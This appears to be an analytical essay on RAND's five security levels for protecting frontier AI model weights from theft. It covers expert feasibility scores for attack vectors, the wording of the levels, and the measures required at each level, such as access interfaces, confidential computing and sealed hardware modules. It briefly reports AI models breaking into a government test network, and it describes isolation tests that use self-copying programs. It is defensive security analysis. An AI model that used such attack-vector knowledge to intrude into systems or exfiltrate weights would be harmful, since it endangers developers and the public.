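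Repetition matters most for attacks that are cheap and carry little risk. Planting malicious code in a public software package scores 1 for OC1, but an amateur can upload packages repeatedly. In 2024 attackers uploaded so many malicious packages to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, that it briefly stopped accepting new accounts and projects. An armed break-in also scores 1 for OC1, but few amateurs would get a second attempt, and the company would post more guards after the first.

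A higher threshold would have made the lower levels much less demanding. If RAND had required a score of at least 3, meaning a chance of 40 per cent or more, SL1 would have to deal with only 3 vectors instead of 10. The distribution from SL1 to SL5 would be 3, 2, 14, 10 and 7. The remaining two vectors, military takeover and intentional backdoors in the access control system, would never count as feasible.

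Many assignments are also sensitive to small errors in the scores. For 28 of the 38 vectors, the first score above 1 is exactly 2. If the experts had rated any of these vectors one point lower in that category, it would have moved to a later level, except for military takeover, which would not have been assigned to any level.

### How reliable the scores are

Any of the scores could plausibly be off by one point, given how RAND arrived at them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. After the first round they saw tentative scores, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on those they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or verbal comments instead of numbers. RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of expert opinion rather than mathematical averages. The table gives no range for any score and does not show how many experts commented on it.

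The experts largely agreed about the four categories of ordinary digital security: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining access controls, and bypassing them. They disagreed much more about physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and nontrivial access to data. Side channels and zero-days at scale were especially contentious. For all vectors, their views were closer on OC1 to OC3 than on OC4 and OC5. They increasingly agreed that insiders were a serious risk.

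Most experts agreed that nobody really knew how feasible AI-specific attacks were. Their opinions on model extraction, in which an attacker works out the weights from a model's answers, ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Researchers had extracted one part of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access, but a full set of weights is far larger. Model extraction's scores of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 are a compromise that neither side would accept. If those who think it very easy are right, measures against it should start well below SL4.

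This uncertainty is greatest at the boundary between SL3 and SL4. Of the nine vectors that only states can feasibly use, seven belong to categories on which the experts disagreed, and model extraction is an eighth. The remaining one, the intentional backdoor, is the only one from ordinary digital security. By contrast, eight of the ten vectors assigned to SL1 come from the categories with little disagreement. The table is therefore much more reliable for the lowest level than for distinguishing what criminals can do from what only states can do.

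RAND thinks the scores may well understate the threat, mainly because states keep so much of what they do secret. Most advanced attackers stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of major state operations they knew about had never become public. States may also have methods that nobody outside has thought of. Differential cryptanalysis, a technique that could break most ciphers of its time, became public only in the late 1980s. IBM had discovered it by 1974 and found that the US National Security Agency already knew about it. A list of attack vectors compiled from public knowledge in 1980 would have left it out.

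This argument is convincing for OC4 and OC5, but it has little bearing on amateurs and criminals. Two features of the method may also have pushed the scores up. RAND disregarded opinions that the evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that a group could not carry out an attack it had already made several times. Evidence can rarely refute an overestimate, because nobody can prove that a state lacks a secret ability. An AI developer with better protection than an average technology company should also be harder to attack than the scores indicate.

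The scores for less capable attackers are probably now too low. They describe what was feasible in 2024, and RAND marked seven vectors as likely to change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific attacks. It did not mark the expansion of illegitimate access, in which an attacker uses a foothold in a network to gain further permissions. Much of what OpenAI's models did in the UK AI Security Institute's test network in 2026 was this kind of expansion, at a median cost that an OC1 attacker could afford. The table gives an OC1 attacker only a 20 to 40 per cent chance of success against a company with ordinary protection.

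### Where expert judgement overrode the rule

The finished benchmarks follow the rule in many places. For example, organisational leverage, which means gaining power over a company through investments or grants, first becomes feasible at OC4, so investor vetting appears at SL4. Limits on how many queries a customer can send to a model appear at SL3, where model distillation becomes feasible.

Other measures start later than the rule would suggest. Prompt-triggered code execution scores 2 for OC1, but measures to make the model itself more robust start only at SL2. Monitoring of extra copies of the weights also starts only at SL2, although an amateur has a 20 to 40 per cent chance of exploiting those copies.

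Eavesdropping shows why one starting level per vector is too simple. It first scores above 1 at OC3, so the rule gives it a starting level of SL3. But RAND requires encryption of weights in transit at SL2 and protection of the storage setup against eavesdropping at SL4. Cost and usefulness seem to have mattered as much as the score, since encryption is routine and also protects against other attacks, while shielding a storage facility is expensive.

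RAND acknowledges that it did not follow a "strict formulaic process". Besides the scores, it considered how measures work together and whether a system needs several layers of defence in case one fails. It could hardly have relied on the scores alone at SL1, because they describe the risk that remains for a company assumed to have the SL1 measures already. They therefore cannot show which of those measures the company needed.

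## What a security level states

RAND defines each of the five levels by the attacks a system should withstand, and lists the protective measures separately in the benchmarks. All five definitions begin with "A system that", so a level applies to the system holding a model's weights and not automatically to the whole company. The table breaks the definitions into their parts.

| Level | Operations to stop | How many of them | Strength of the claim |
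|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | No qualifier | "can likely thwart" |
| SL2 | Professional opportunistic efforts, with moderate effort or no particular target (OC2) | "most" | "can likely thwart" |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3) | No qualifier | "can likely thwart" |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | "most" | "can likely thwart" |
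| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions (OC5) | "most" | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" |

The definitions of SL1 and SL3 omit the word "most". Taken literally, they would require an SL3 system to stop every crime syndicate, while an SL2 system could let a few lone professionals through. RAND probably did not intend this. Its examples for SL3 include only "many" of the best-known criminal groups, and an SL3 system must also meet SL2.

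The change of wording at SL5 is more important. Up to SL4, a system meets the definition if it will probably stop the attack, but at SL5 it only has to be reasonable to claim that the system would stop most attacks. Repeated thefts by crime syndicates would show that a supposed SL3 system was not at SL3. But if a state steals the weights from a supposed SL5 system, the owner can answer that the claim was plausible beforehand, or that this attack was one of the few not covered by "most", so hardly any evidence could prove the owner wrong.

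The word "most" also weakens the definition more at the top level than at lower ones. OC5 operations are so rare that a developer may face only one or two in a decade. A system that stopped four out of five would meet the definition, but the developer would still have lost the weights and could not recall the stolen copy.

The cautious wording at SL5, "could plausibly be claimed", reflects what the experts told RAND. They largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require and differed over details at SL3. On SL4 and SL5, their views ranged from the belief that the SL3 measures are enough against every attacker to the belief that no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The cautious wording is about as much as such a group could have agreed on, and RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. But the deep disagreement begins at SL4, where the definition still uses the firmer "can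 likely", so a reader who notices only the change of wording at SL5 will be too confident in SL4.

People often drop the qualifications when they use the term. RAND does so in its own introduction to the levels, which describes an SL5 system as "protected from" top-priority operations. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes "Security Level 5 facilities" designed to protect models against the most advanced states. In the draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, an SL5 system "could plausibly thwart" such operations. Omitting "claimed" makes this a statement about the system, and omitting "most" makes it seem to cover all such operations. *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains SL5 as "you are the priority target of a nation state cyber effort", which describes the threat but not whether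 the system can withstand it.

### The argument for common levels

Companies have long protected trade secrets without a public scale for how well they do it. RAND argues that frontier AI is different because a theft could harm the public as well as the developer. If a future model can help someone attack a country or build a weapon, people who never dealt with the company will bear much of the damage. This is not true of every model, but it is plausible for the ones RAND had in mind.

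Outsiders need some way to judge a developer's security, because the developer's own interests may lead it to spend too little. Suppose that a theft would cost the developer $200 million and everyone else $2 billion, and that a $50 million measure would make the theft ten percentage points less likely. The measure would save the developer $20 million on average, which is less than its cost. Counting everyone's losses, it would save $220 million. RAND accepts that developers have good reasons to keep many details of their defences private, but points out that one security team's "idiosyncratic view" could then affect far more people than the company's owners. It adds that policymakers need to be able to discuss security with companies, whether they plan to regulate them or rely on voluntary commitments.

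General security frameworks, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), have moved away from fixed levels and towards helping each organisation set its own requirements. RAND thinks this works well when an organisation is mainly responsible for its own finances, but two organisations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what they need to stop the same attacker. Some experts RAND interviewed insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unjustified. If an expert from each camp ran security at competing companies, both could sincerely tell a government that their weights were secure and mean different things.

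RAND concludes that developers and policymakers need levels that mean the same to everyone, or what its summary calls "a shared language". The argument most strongly supports describing attackers in a common way. A government that asks for protection against OC3 operations at least tells every company the same thing. The argument gives weaker support to a common list of measures, since an inspector with full access could judge each company's defences individually. But few outsiders have that access. Someone who hears only that a system can withstand crime syndicates doesn't know what to ask next, and a list of the measures experts would expect suggests some first questions.

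### Fixed lists and a company's real needs

RAND itself raises the objection that a fixed list of security measures can distract a company from its real weaknesses. Suppose a company has completed almost every measure for its level, but a research team keeps an extra copy of the weights on a badly protected server. A thief needs only that copy. Another year spent on better locks and guards would complete more of the list but leave the server just as exposed. RAND warns that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, so the share of measures completed is a poor guide to how secure a system is.

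RAND replies that a company can follow every instruction in a very flexible framework and still be insecure, because the instructions don't specify what to build. RAND also doesn't require companies to follow its lists exactly. It describes them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and wants them to inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. A company can depart from the list if it achieves similar goals in another way, but it should worry if it consistently falls short of what experts expect at that level.

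This answer works well for a security team that can adapt the list, but it is less satisfying for policymakers, who were the reason for having common levels. Each time a company substitutes one measure for another, somebody has to decide whether the two are equivalent, and companies at the same nominal level become harder to compare. RAND concedes that deciding which real systems meet a level is "challenging and even controversial".

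RAND also has no control over how others use the levels. Thiergart and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort involving AI companies and government specialists, have begun to turn SL5 into a standard. They wrote their requirements as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use. If a regulator or customer made such a standard binding, a company would have much less freedom to choose its own solution.

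### Other scales with similar names

Security specialists already had several numbered scales when RAND published its own, and the abbreviation "SL" was taken.

| Scale | What it applies to | What distinguishes the levels |
|---|---|---|
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | How an organisation manages its cyber risk | No security levels; four optional tiers describe how rigorous the management is |
| ISA/IEC 62443 | Industrial control systems, such as those in factories and power plants | Four levels, SL1 to SL4, based on the attacker |
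| FIPS 140-3 | Cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that performs encryption | Four levels, based on protective features such as resistance to tampering |
| SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) | The process that produces a piece of software | Levels based on how hard it is to tamper with that process and its records |
| AI developers' safety levels | AI models | What the model can do and which safeguards it therefore needs |
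| RAND's security levels | Systems that hold model weights | Five levels, SL1 to SL5, based on the attacker |

ISA/IEC 62443 is the most similar framework. Its SL1 covers casual or accidental violations. SL2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation. SL3 covers attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, and skills specific to control systems. SL4 covers attackers with extensive resources and high motivation. Both scales rank protection by the attacker it should stop, but "moderate resources" is much more open to interpretation than RAND's description of ten professionals with $1 million. RAND also does not grade motivation separately, so it affects a rating only through the resources an attacker commits.

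The shared abbreviation causes confusion because the same label refers to different attackers. An engineer who knows the industrial standard may assume "SL4" is the top level, but RAND's SL4 is one level below the top and covers defense against the routine operations of intelligence agencies.

FIPS 140-3 and SLSA apply to parts of a system, so their levels do not correspond to RAND's either. Thiergart and colleagues require at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between SL5 facilities, and RAND's list for SL4 includes SLSA Level 3 for all software. A company could buy encryption devices certified at the highest FIPS level and still be at SL1, for example if anyone on its staff could copy the weights.

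RAND places its lists of measures closer to these specialised standards than to the NIST framework. A standard for one type of system can be concrete because the systems have a lot in common. Frontier developers are also alike in important ways, since they all guard very large files that many customers need to use at the same time. But RAND's lists cover much more than an encryption device, including staff, buildings and suppliers, so they leave more to judgement than a standard like FIPS 140-3.

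The safety levels in developers' own policies complement RAND's. A developer uses its own levels to decide which attackers it has to keep away from the weights, based on what the model can do, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. It then uses RAND's levels to choose measures against those attackers. If the developer is wrong about the attackers, the second step is useless, however good the measures are.

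RAND leaves others to decide which security level a model needs. Its levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required", so neither an SL2 nor an SL5 rating shows by itself that a model is adequately protected. Whoever decides has to consider what the model can do, whether that could threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether people can get similar capabilities elsewhere. A model that needs SL4 at release might need a much lower level once comparable weights are free to download.

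Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made the conditional form explicit when they applied the framework to research secrets. They call their version "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and say it describes only what an organisation would probably need to protect a given secret against a given attacker, if it wanted to or others expected it to. They therefore accept that a developer might choose the fourth level for its weights and the second for its research secrets.

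### No probability and no time span

None of the five definitions contains a probability. "Likely" normally means more than 50 per cent, but one reader may take it to mean 60 per cent and another 95. The percentages behind RAND's feasibility scores can't supply the missing probability, because they apply to single attack vectors against a company at SL1.

The definitions also do not specify how long the protection should last. The categories of attacker fill part of this gap, because each includes the time the attackers can spend. An SL3 system should therefore withstand a syndicate that works on it for several months. But the definition does not cover a second syndicate that tries after the first gives up, and a developer may need to keep its weights secret for much longer than one operation lasts.

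In a public online exchange about protecting models that could greatly speed up AI research, two people tried to put numbers on SL5. One wanted enough security to give a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing over two years, and thought SL5 roughly corresponded to this. The other replied that no measures, RAND's or anyone else's, would provide that protection, short of not creating the model.

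The sceptic and the first participant initially had different attackers in mind when they discussed a "top priority" operation. The sceptic took thephrase to mean one of the three highest priorities of the entire Chinese state, comparable to its survival. The first participant meant one of the three most important cyber operations of the year, and quoted the definition of OC5. The sceptic accepted that this was a smaller threat, but still thought it unreasonable to expect a file in constant use to stay safe from it for two years.

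RAND's definition of the attacker cleared up the first misunderstanding within a few messages. Its definition of the level could not settle the rest of the dispute, because the first participant had added the 80 to 90 per cent and the two years. Both participants could have accepted that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such operations and still disagreed about whether the weights would remain secure. They were also arguing about the part of the problem that RAND considers unsolved. RAND thought that protecting an internet-connected model against the most capable states was not yet feasible and called for new hardware to make it so. It differs from the sceptic mainly in thinking that efforts to develop such hardware could succeed.

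The meaning of a percentage depends heavily on the time span. If the risk stays constant, an 80 to 90 per cent chance of keeping the weights for two years is equivalent to a 95 to 97 per cent chance for six months and only a 57 to 77 per cent chance for five years. A developer that expects its model to be obsolete in six months might find these odds acceptable, but someone worried about the model's usefulness for building weapons might not, because the weights would remain dangerous after five years.

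If RAND had put numbers into the definitions, nobody could have checked them at the top of the scale. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system stops at least 80 per cent of operations, an evaluator would have to see it defeat 14 in a row, assuming the operations are independent and equally difficult. This is easy for amateur attacks, which companies see all the time. But even the most capable states carry out only a handful of OC5 operations across all their targets, and the developer may never learn about the ones that failed. A figure for SL5 would have been expert opinion, and the experts could not agree on whether such a system was possible.

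A number can still be useful as a target, even if nobody can measure whether a system meets it. If a government asked for SL4 "with no more than a 10 per cent chance of theft in three years", experts who disagreed about whether a system qualified would at least be answering the same question.

The first participant in the exchange also pointed out that the scale has no level for the unprecedented effort a state might make to steal a model that could transform its economy or military. An operation with 5,000 people and $10 billion would exceed OC5, and no system can be rated against it because SL5 is the highest rating.

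## The benchmark system for each level

RAND's benchmark system for each level is a list of protective measures, and each level from SL2 upwards includes all the measures of the levels below it. The overview tables list 26 measures for SL1 and add 40 at SL2, 40 at SL3, 41 at SL4 and 17 at SL5, for a total of 164. SL5 adds the fewest measures but is still more than a small step, because for models in commercial use, one of the 17 depends on a type of device that did not exist in 2024.

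About a third of the measures protect the weights themselves, covering where the company stores them, who can access them and through what kind of interface. Other groups cover the rest of the company's network, its staff, the testing of its defences and the size of its security team. A small group makes the model itself harder to exploit, for example by adding secret text before each user's prompt (SL2) or making the model's response time independent of the values of its weights (SL5). RAND considers this group less reliable than most of the others because the field is young.

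The lists do not rank the measures by importance. The experts agreed more on which measures to include than on which contribute most to security, so a company that can afford only half of a list gets little guidance on which half to choose. RAND does recommend that a company have mature versions of the measures at one level before it spends heavily on the next, since costs rise steeply. But a company that has to climb several levels within a few years should start early on anything that takes years to build.

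The benchmarks are meant to protect a model in five environments: training, research on the trained model, use within the company, use by customers over the internet, and on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model. They fit on-premises deployment worst. SL3 bars third-party services from accessing the weights, and SL4 extends the ban to all third parties. A customer with a readable copy would break both rules, and the leak of Mistral's Miqu model came from such a customer. RAND explicitly recommends only one design for on-premises use, the missing device at SL5.

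Software updates are a good example of how a measure changes from level to level.

| Level | Deadline for employees' devices | Deadline for production systems | Other rules for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Two weeks | A month, if updating is difficult or risky | The company checks the reputation of important software before adopting it |
| SL2 | 7 days | 21 days | Devices that miss the deadline lose access |
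| SL3 | 2 days for critical security updates | 7 days for critical security updates | The company tracks all installed software and blocks programs it knows to be a problem |
| SL4 | No new deadline | No new deadline | Only approved applications run on devices with access |
| SL5 | No new deadline | No new deadline | The company writes its own software or gets it from an extremely reliable source |

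The deadlines for installing security updates get shorter up to SL3 and then stay the same, because faster updating does little against an intelligence agency with a stock of zero-days. From SL4 onwards, the company instead reduces the amount of software that an attacker could exploit. The deadlines may also need revision, because seven days is a long time to leave a known flaw open when GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke into the UK AI Security Institute's test network in less than a day.

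### SL1 and SL2: ordinary security and its consistent use

SL1 is ordinary commercial security. The company keeps most copies of the weights with a standard cloud provider, which supplies the guards and locks as part of its service. The company encrypts the weights, limits access to the groups of employees who need it and logs who opens them. Each employee has their own account, with a password that is typically eight characters long and a second login step, usually a text message or an app. The security team may be a single person, who checks the system for flaws at least once a year.

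RAND advises companies at this level to buy their security rather than build it. A small team that writes its own login system is more likely to create new weaknesses than to remove old ones. Custom work becomes worthwhile only at about SL3, and even then the company should build on established products.

SL2 consists mostly of well-known good practices, but the company must apply them everywhere. The main danger is a blind spot, such as one group of accounts without a second login step. The weights may now be kept only on servers, never on laptops, and a key management system holds the keys that decrypt them. Security staff send colleagues fake phishing emails to find out who needs more training. A qualified team is on call around the clock, and an accredited outside firm must test the system before the company may consider it secure.

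Hardware security keys replace codes from text messages and apps for anything that involves the weights. These keys are small devices, often plugged into a USB port, that prove the user's identity to a website. An employee can be tricked into typing a code into an attacker's fake page, but a hardware key checks which site it is communicating with, so the fake page gets nothing it can use. At SL2, employees have to use the key for every sensitive action or use it again after a short period, such as 60 seconds.

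RAND is less clear about copies of the weights. In its summary of SL2, it describes centralising them on a limited number of monitored systems as "critical". But its detailed list allows for researchers having made untracked copies on other servers, provided that the company either blocks copies that break the rules or regularly searches for them. A firm rule against extra copies comes only at SL3. Since a company can't protect copies it doesn't know about, it would do well to follow the stricter summary at SL2.

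SL2 offers little protection against insiders because of its access rules. Only relevant employees can reach the weights, but they include the whole development team that works with them. A researcher on that team could steal the weights without breaking in. The system records every sensitive action in a log that nobody can edit, which may help the company identify the thief, but only after the weights have been stolen.

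### SL3: no direct access, even for authorised staff

At SL3 the company has to assume that an attacker may be an employee, may have a zero-day, or may have studied the system for longer than its developers did. RAND's main response is to shrink the attack surface, or every part of the system that an attacker can interact with. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". On this view, a company that exposes a lot of code should expect someone to find a flaw in it eventually.

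The biggest change for staff is that nobody may read the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. Authorised employees have to work through one of three kinds of interface.

| Interface | What the user can do | What prevents copying | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Reviewed functions | Run the model or fine-tune it through a fixed set of operations | The security team has checked that the operations are hard to abuse | Customers, for running the model; trusted researchers, for fine-tuning |
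| B. Limited output | Run any code on the weights | Only a small amount of data can leave the server | At most 100 people |
| C. Isolated network | Run any code and see unlimited output | The machine has no connections, and no electronic devices enter or leave the room | At most 50 people |

Through Interface A, the company can accept only text from customers and return only the model's answer or its scores for possible next tokens. Fine-tuning is harder to support because it involves working backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust the weights. RAND suggests two functions. The first takes a numerical form of the input and returns the results from the model's last layer. The second takes the desired direction of change at the last layer and returns the corresponding change at the input. Researchers can then get the numbers they need for an experiment without receiving the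 weights.

A function that returns only one weight at a time can still leak all of them, because a user can call it repeatedly until the copy is complete. Letting researchers choose any loss function (the formula that measures how wrong a model's answer is) is also unsafe, because one of them could write a formula that returns the value of a chosen weight. The security team therefore has to consider what someone could learn from thousands of calls, as well as from a single call.

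Interfaces B and C give researchers more freedom. B depends on an output limit far below the size of the weights, while C relies on how little information people can carry out of a room in their heads or on paper. C is expensive and hard to extend to many researchers, and RAND expects it to become harder to ensure that nobody is carrying a hidden device. The restrictions will disrupt existing work. Popular tools for debugging models and for interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, need full access to the weights and so fit none of the three interfaces.

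A further cap allows only 20 people to make full copies of the weights, for example to set up a new data centre. Each copy also needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. The caps are a compromise between experts who disagreed about how far to restrict access. RAND is not entirely consistent about them, as its description of interface B suggests 50 accounts with permission to extract data, while its access rules allow 100 people. Employees may not share accounts, so half of those 100 people would have no account.

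Nevo's calculation about insiders shows why the caps are not enough on their own. With the same 98 per cent confidence in each person, the chance of at least one leak is 87 per cent for 100 people and 33 per cent for 20. Both figures would be unacceptable if everyone in the group could copy the file, so the caps only make sense together with the interfaces, which a willing thief would also have to get around.

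The company also has to prevent any one person from weakening the interface. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, with no way around this rule, such as a command that forces a change through. Security staff review sensitive actions before they take effect, which may cause considerable delays. Permissions expire and need regular renewal.

Under an insider threat programme, the company checks the background of every employee and screens those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems every six months. It tells staff that it monitors their use of the weights, partly to deter theft, and trains them to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, in which people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases. This is a good reason to make reporting easy, but it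 is weaker evidence that reports would catch most thieves, because the study covers only those who were caught, and in most cases nobody had noticed anything.

Outsiders face new obstacles too. Every route from a public area to the servers has at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints, and guards search the premises for intruders about once an hour. Suppliers that could reach sensitive material need security as good as the company's own. RAND includes air-conditioning suppliers, like the one through which hackers broke into Target's network. An elite outside team tests the whole system, with access to its design, its code and an employee's login details.

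The security team should have at least 24 people or 5 per cent of the company's staff, whichever is larger, so a company with 3,000 employees would need 150 security staff. At least one member of the team should have practical experience of state hacking operations, in either attack or defence.

### SL4: trust moves from software to hardware

An intelligence agency with many zero-days can probably defeat any particular piece of software. RAND therefore does not trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most important points of an SL4 system, and wants the company to build the critical protections into specialised hardware. An attacker might exploit a flaw in a program that blocks forbidden transfers and switch it off, but there is no such setting to change on a cable that cannot carry enough data or a machine whose wireless module has been removed.

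The weights move to what the report calls a protected setup, a single server or a whole data centre that is physically separate from everything else and has only a few, precisely defined connections. The machines must not share a room with untrusted devices or be visible through a window. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet these conditions, since the company would need at least a separate room for its hardware. Guards and electronic systems watch every entrance, so that even two people acting together cannot reach the machines without someone else's approval.

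All traffic between the protected setup and the outside passes through interface hardware that cannot run arbitrary code. RAND suggests field-programmable gate arrays, which are chips whose circuits the owner can configure after manufacture, or chips with permanently fixed circuits if the interface will rarely change. An attacker who takes control of an ordinary server can run any software on it, but the interface chip supports only requests to run the model and, if necessary, to train it. This restriction seems to rule out using SL3's interface B from an ordinary office, because researchers could no longer send in arbitrary code. Those who need to run their own code would probably have to work inside the protected setup.

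*Confidential computing* protects the weights while the model is running. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to calculate with it, and someone who controls the machine can then read it. Confidential computing does the calculation in a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. As *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, even the main operating system never has the keys to the encrypted memory. In a process called attestation, the hardware can also issue a signed record of the software it loaded, so that someone elsewhere can check it before trusting the machine with data.

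The experts agreed overwhelmingly that this technology was an important next step. But companies can use it for many purposes, such as hiding customers' data from a cloud provider, and not all of these protect the weights. RAND set three conditions:

- The trusted execution environment has to withstand physical attacks.
- It must itself generate the key that encrypts the weights, and the key must never leave it.
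- It may run only signed code that someone has audited in advance, and this code may output nothing except the model's response.

The third condition matters because the hardware protects whatever program it runs, even one that prints out the weights. The second condition creates a practical problem for large services. Because a key never leaves the environment that made it, each environment needs a copy of the weights encrypted with its own key. RAND gives only a few lines of instructions, but a later white paper by Irregular and Anthropic on running models this way covers the design in more detail.

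In 2024, confidential computing was not yet ready for production on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Blackwell GPUs can now protect the weights in their memory, on the link to the main processor and on the links between GPUs. Frontier models need protection on the links between GPUs because they are too large for a single chip.

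The condition about physical attacks remains unmet. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, notes that the system's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the connections inside. The main processor is also a weak point, because the protected software that configures the GPU runs there. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that researchers compromised encrypted data by placing a device between a server processor and its memory. On Intel's chips, the attacker records encrypted values and builds a dictionary that matches them to the original data (Intel, 2025). AMD plans no fix, and both AMD and Intel consider such attacks outside the scope of their protection.

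This gap is more serious at SL4 than at lower levels because the attackers have specialists in physical operations and can get their own people hired. Until manufacturers close it, the security of the weights depends on guards and on the honesty of the staff who maintain the machines. The benchmark also requires confidential computing only "when available", so a developer could either argue that no suitable product exists and leave it out, or use current products and accept the gap. Using current products is better because they still protect against an attacker who controls the software but has no physical access to the hardware.

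Many of the remaining measures slow down or expose an attacker who is already inside. At least 24 hours must pass between proposing and approving a change to the interface code, so an intruder who has taken over several employees' computers can't do both overnight. The company sends logs over a one-way connection to a separate network, where the intruder can't erase them. It also tests the isolation by running a program inside the protected setup that continually tries to copy itself and contact the internet.

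Employees with direct access to the weights go through a programme modelled on the one the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. The security team grows to about 100 people, including at least ten with practical experience of state operations and several top experts who can find important zero-days themselves. For a company with more than 2,000 employees, the 5 per cent rule from SL3 already requires a larger team. The team can veto decisions about products and the working environment, even commercially important ones, and this power may be harder to accept than the team's size.

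No frontier developer could have met all of SL4 in 2024. RAND wants audits of the source code behind all hardware, but calls GPUs and network cards a "particularly large gap". It also expects popular machine learning software would fail a strict review because it depends on so many other programs. A developer would have to put great effort into securing that software or write its own.

### SL5: complete isolation or a sealed device

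At SL5 the weights may exist in only two kinds of place, one of which is a completely isolated network where the company trains the model and does any research that needs direct access to the weights. Data should rarely leave this network, and several people must review and approve anything that does. It leaves on media that are easy to destroy and hold at most a hundredth of the full weights. RAND suggests optical discs.

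An isolated network cannot serve customers over the internet, so RAND proposes a new kind of hardware security module (HSM) for that purpose. An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that uses a secret for a fixed set of operations and never releases it. The organisations that vouch for the identity of websites already keep their most important keys in HSMs, which use the keys to sign certificates. A machine learning version would hold the weights and let users run or fine-tune the model. The hardware itself would enforce the limits on access, so not even a correctly signed program could extract the weights.

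RAND thinks this would be far more robust than anything else it describes, because no person or group could interact with the weights except in a few predetermined ways. It would also leave fewer settings for staff to get wrong. It would not stop customers from learning about the model from its answers, so the company would still need its other defences against distillation and model extraction.

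As far as RAND knew in 2024, nobody had built such a device. An ordinary module protects a key of a few kilobytes at most and performs simple operations with it. The new device would have to hold terabytes and run a frontier model at commercial speed. Large models run on many chips at once, so the devices would have to exchange data quickly without exposing it. RAND did not settle whether one device should be able to copy the weights to another when demand rises, or how to stop someone from reconstructing the weights from the results of fine-tuning.

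The tamper-proof enclosure is supposed to meet "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but that level does not exist. *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Cooper and Schaffer, 2019), the standard that RAND cites, defines four levels. Earlier drafts do not explain the reference either. A 2007 draft had five levels and the 2009 draft went back to four, according to the notice published with NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2009). The reference is most likely a mistake, and the nearest real requirement is Level 4, the highest. A company could not get a Level 6 certificate, but the error probably does little practical harm, because RAND warns that meeting the standard may not be enough and advises companies to consult national security agencies.

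At SL5, any system that holds or can reach the weights needs protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, a US category for highly classified intelligence material. The government rules for such material cover how rooms are built as well as access to them. The developer doesn't need official accreditation. This is much stricter than the government standards that RAND uses at lower levels. At SL3, RAND refers to rules for contractors who handle sensitive but unclassified information, and at SL4 to the strictest baseline of the US programme for approving cloud services.

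Armed guards protect the site, and nobody may work on the system alone. Staff inspect the equipment frequently, perhaps every week, for drill holes, replaced cables and hidden devices. Senior officials and people with access to sensitive material receive physical protection, because a state might threaten them. The company has no way to recover lost keys, because an attacker could use the same method to get them, so losing a key means permanently losing the data it protects.

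Security also takes priority over keeping the service running. If a production system fails, the company has to leave it down rather than connect an outside device to the isolated network, even if that would be the quickest way to find the fault. This is a severe demand for a business whose customers expect constant access. It is easier to justify for a model whose theft could endanger the public than for one that is expensive to replace.

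### Whether anyone can reach SL5

RAND said in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that a developer would probably need help from the national security community. Ready-made products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. RAND also claims to have avoided measures that require novel research or whose feasibility is unknown. That claim is plausible for the guards, the inspections and the isolated network, which all have precedents in government, but much less convincing for the machine learning HSM, because many basic questions about its design were still open.

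A year later, Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that there was still no facility or security plan that could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. He wrote that the US would be years away from such protection even if its national security depended on it tomorrow. He proposed that the government first fund small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. Full-scale facilities would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

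In August 2026 RAND published a design for a data centre of the first kind and concluded that developers could build it "today using proven technologies". The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. Its most important components would come with mathematical proofs that they behave as specified. RAND recommends starting work on detailed designs and prototypes now.

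This revises the 2024 judgement for a narrow set of uses. The data centre would run finished models with fixed software, limited connections and little physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Those limits could work for a government office, but not for a company that serves millions of customers and updates its models every few weeks. Thiergart and colleagues have drafted a standard that also covers training and research, and they aim to make SL5 an option by 2028 or 2029.

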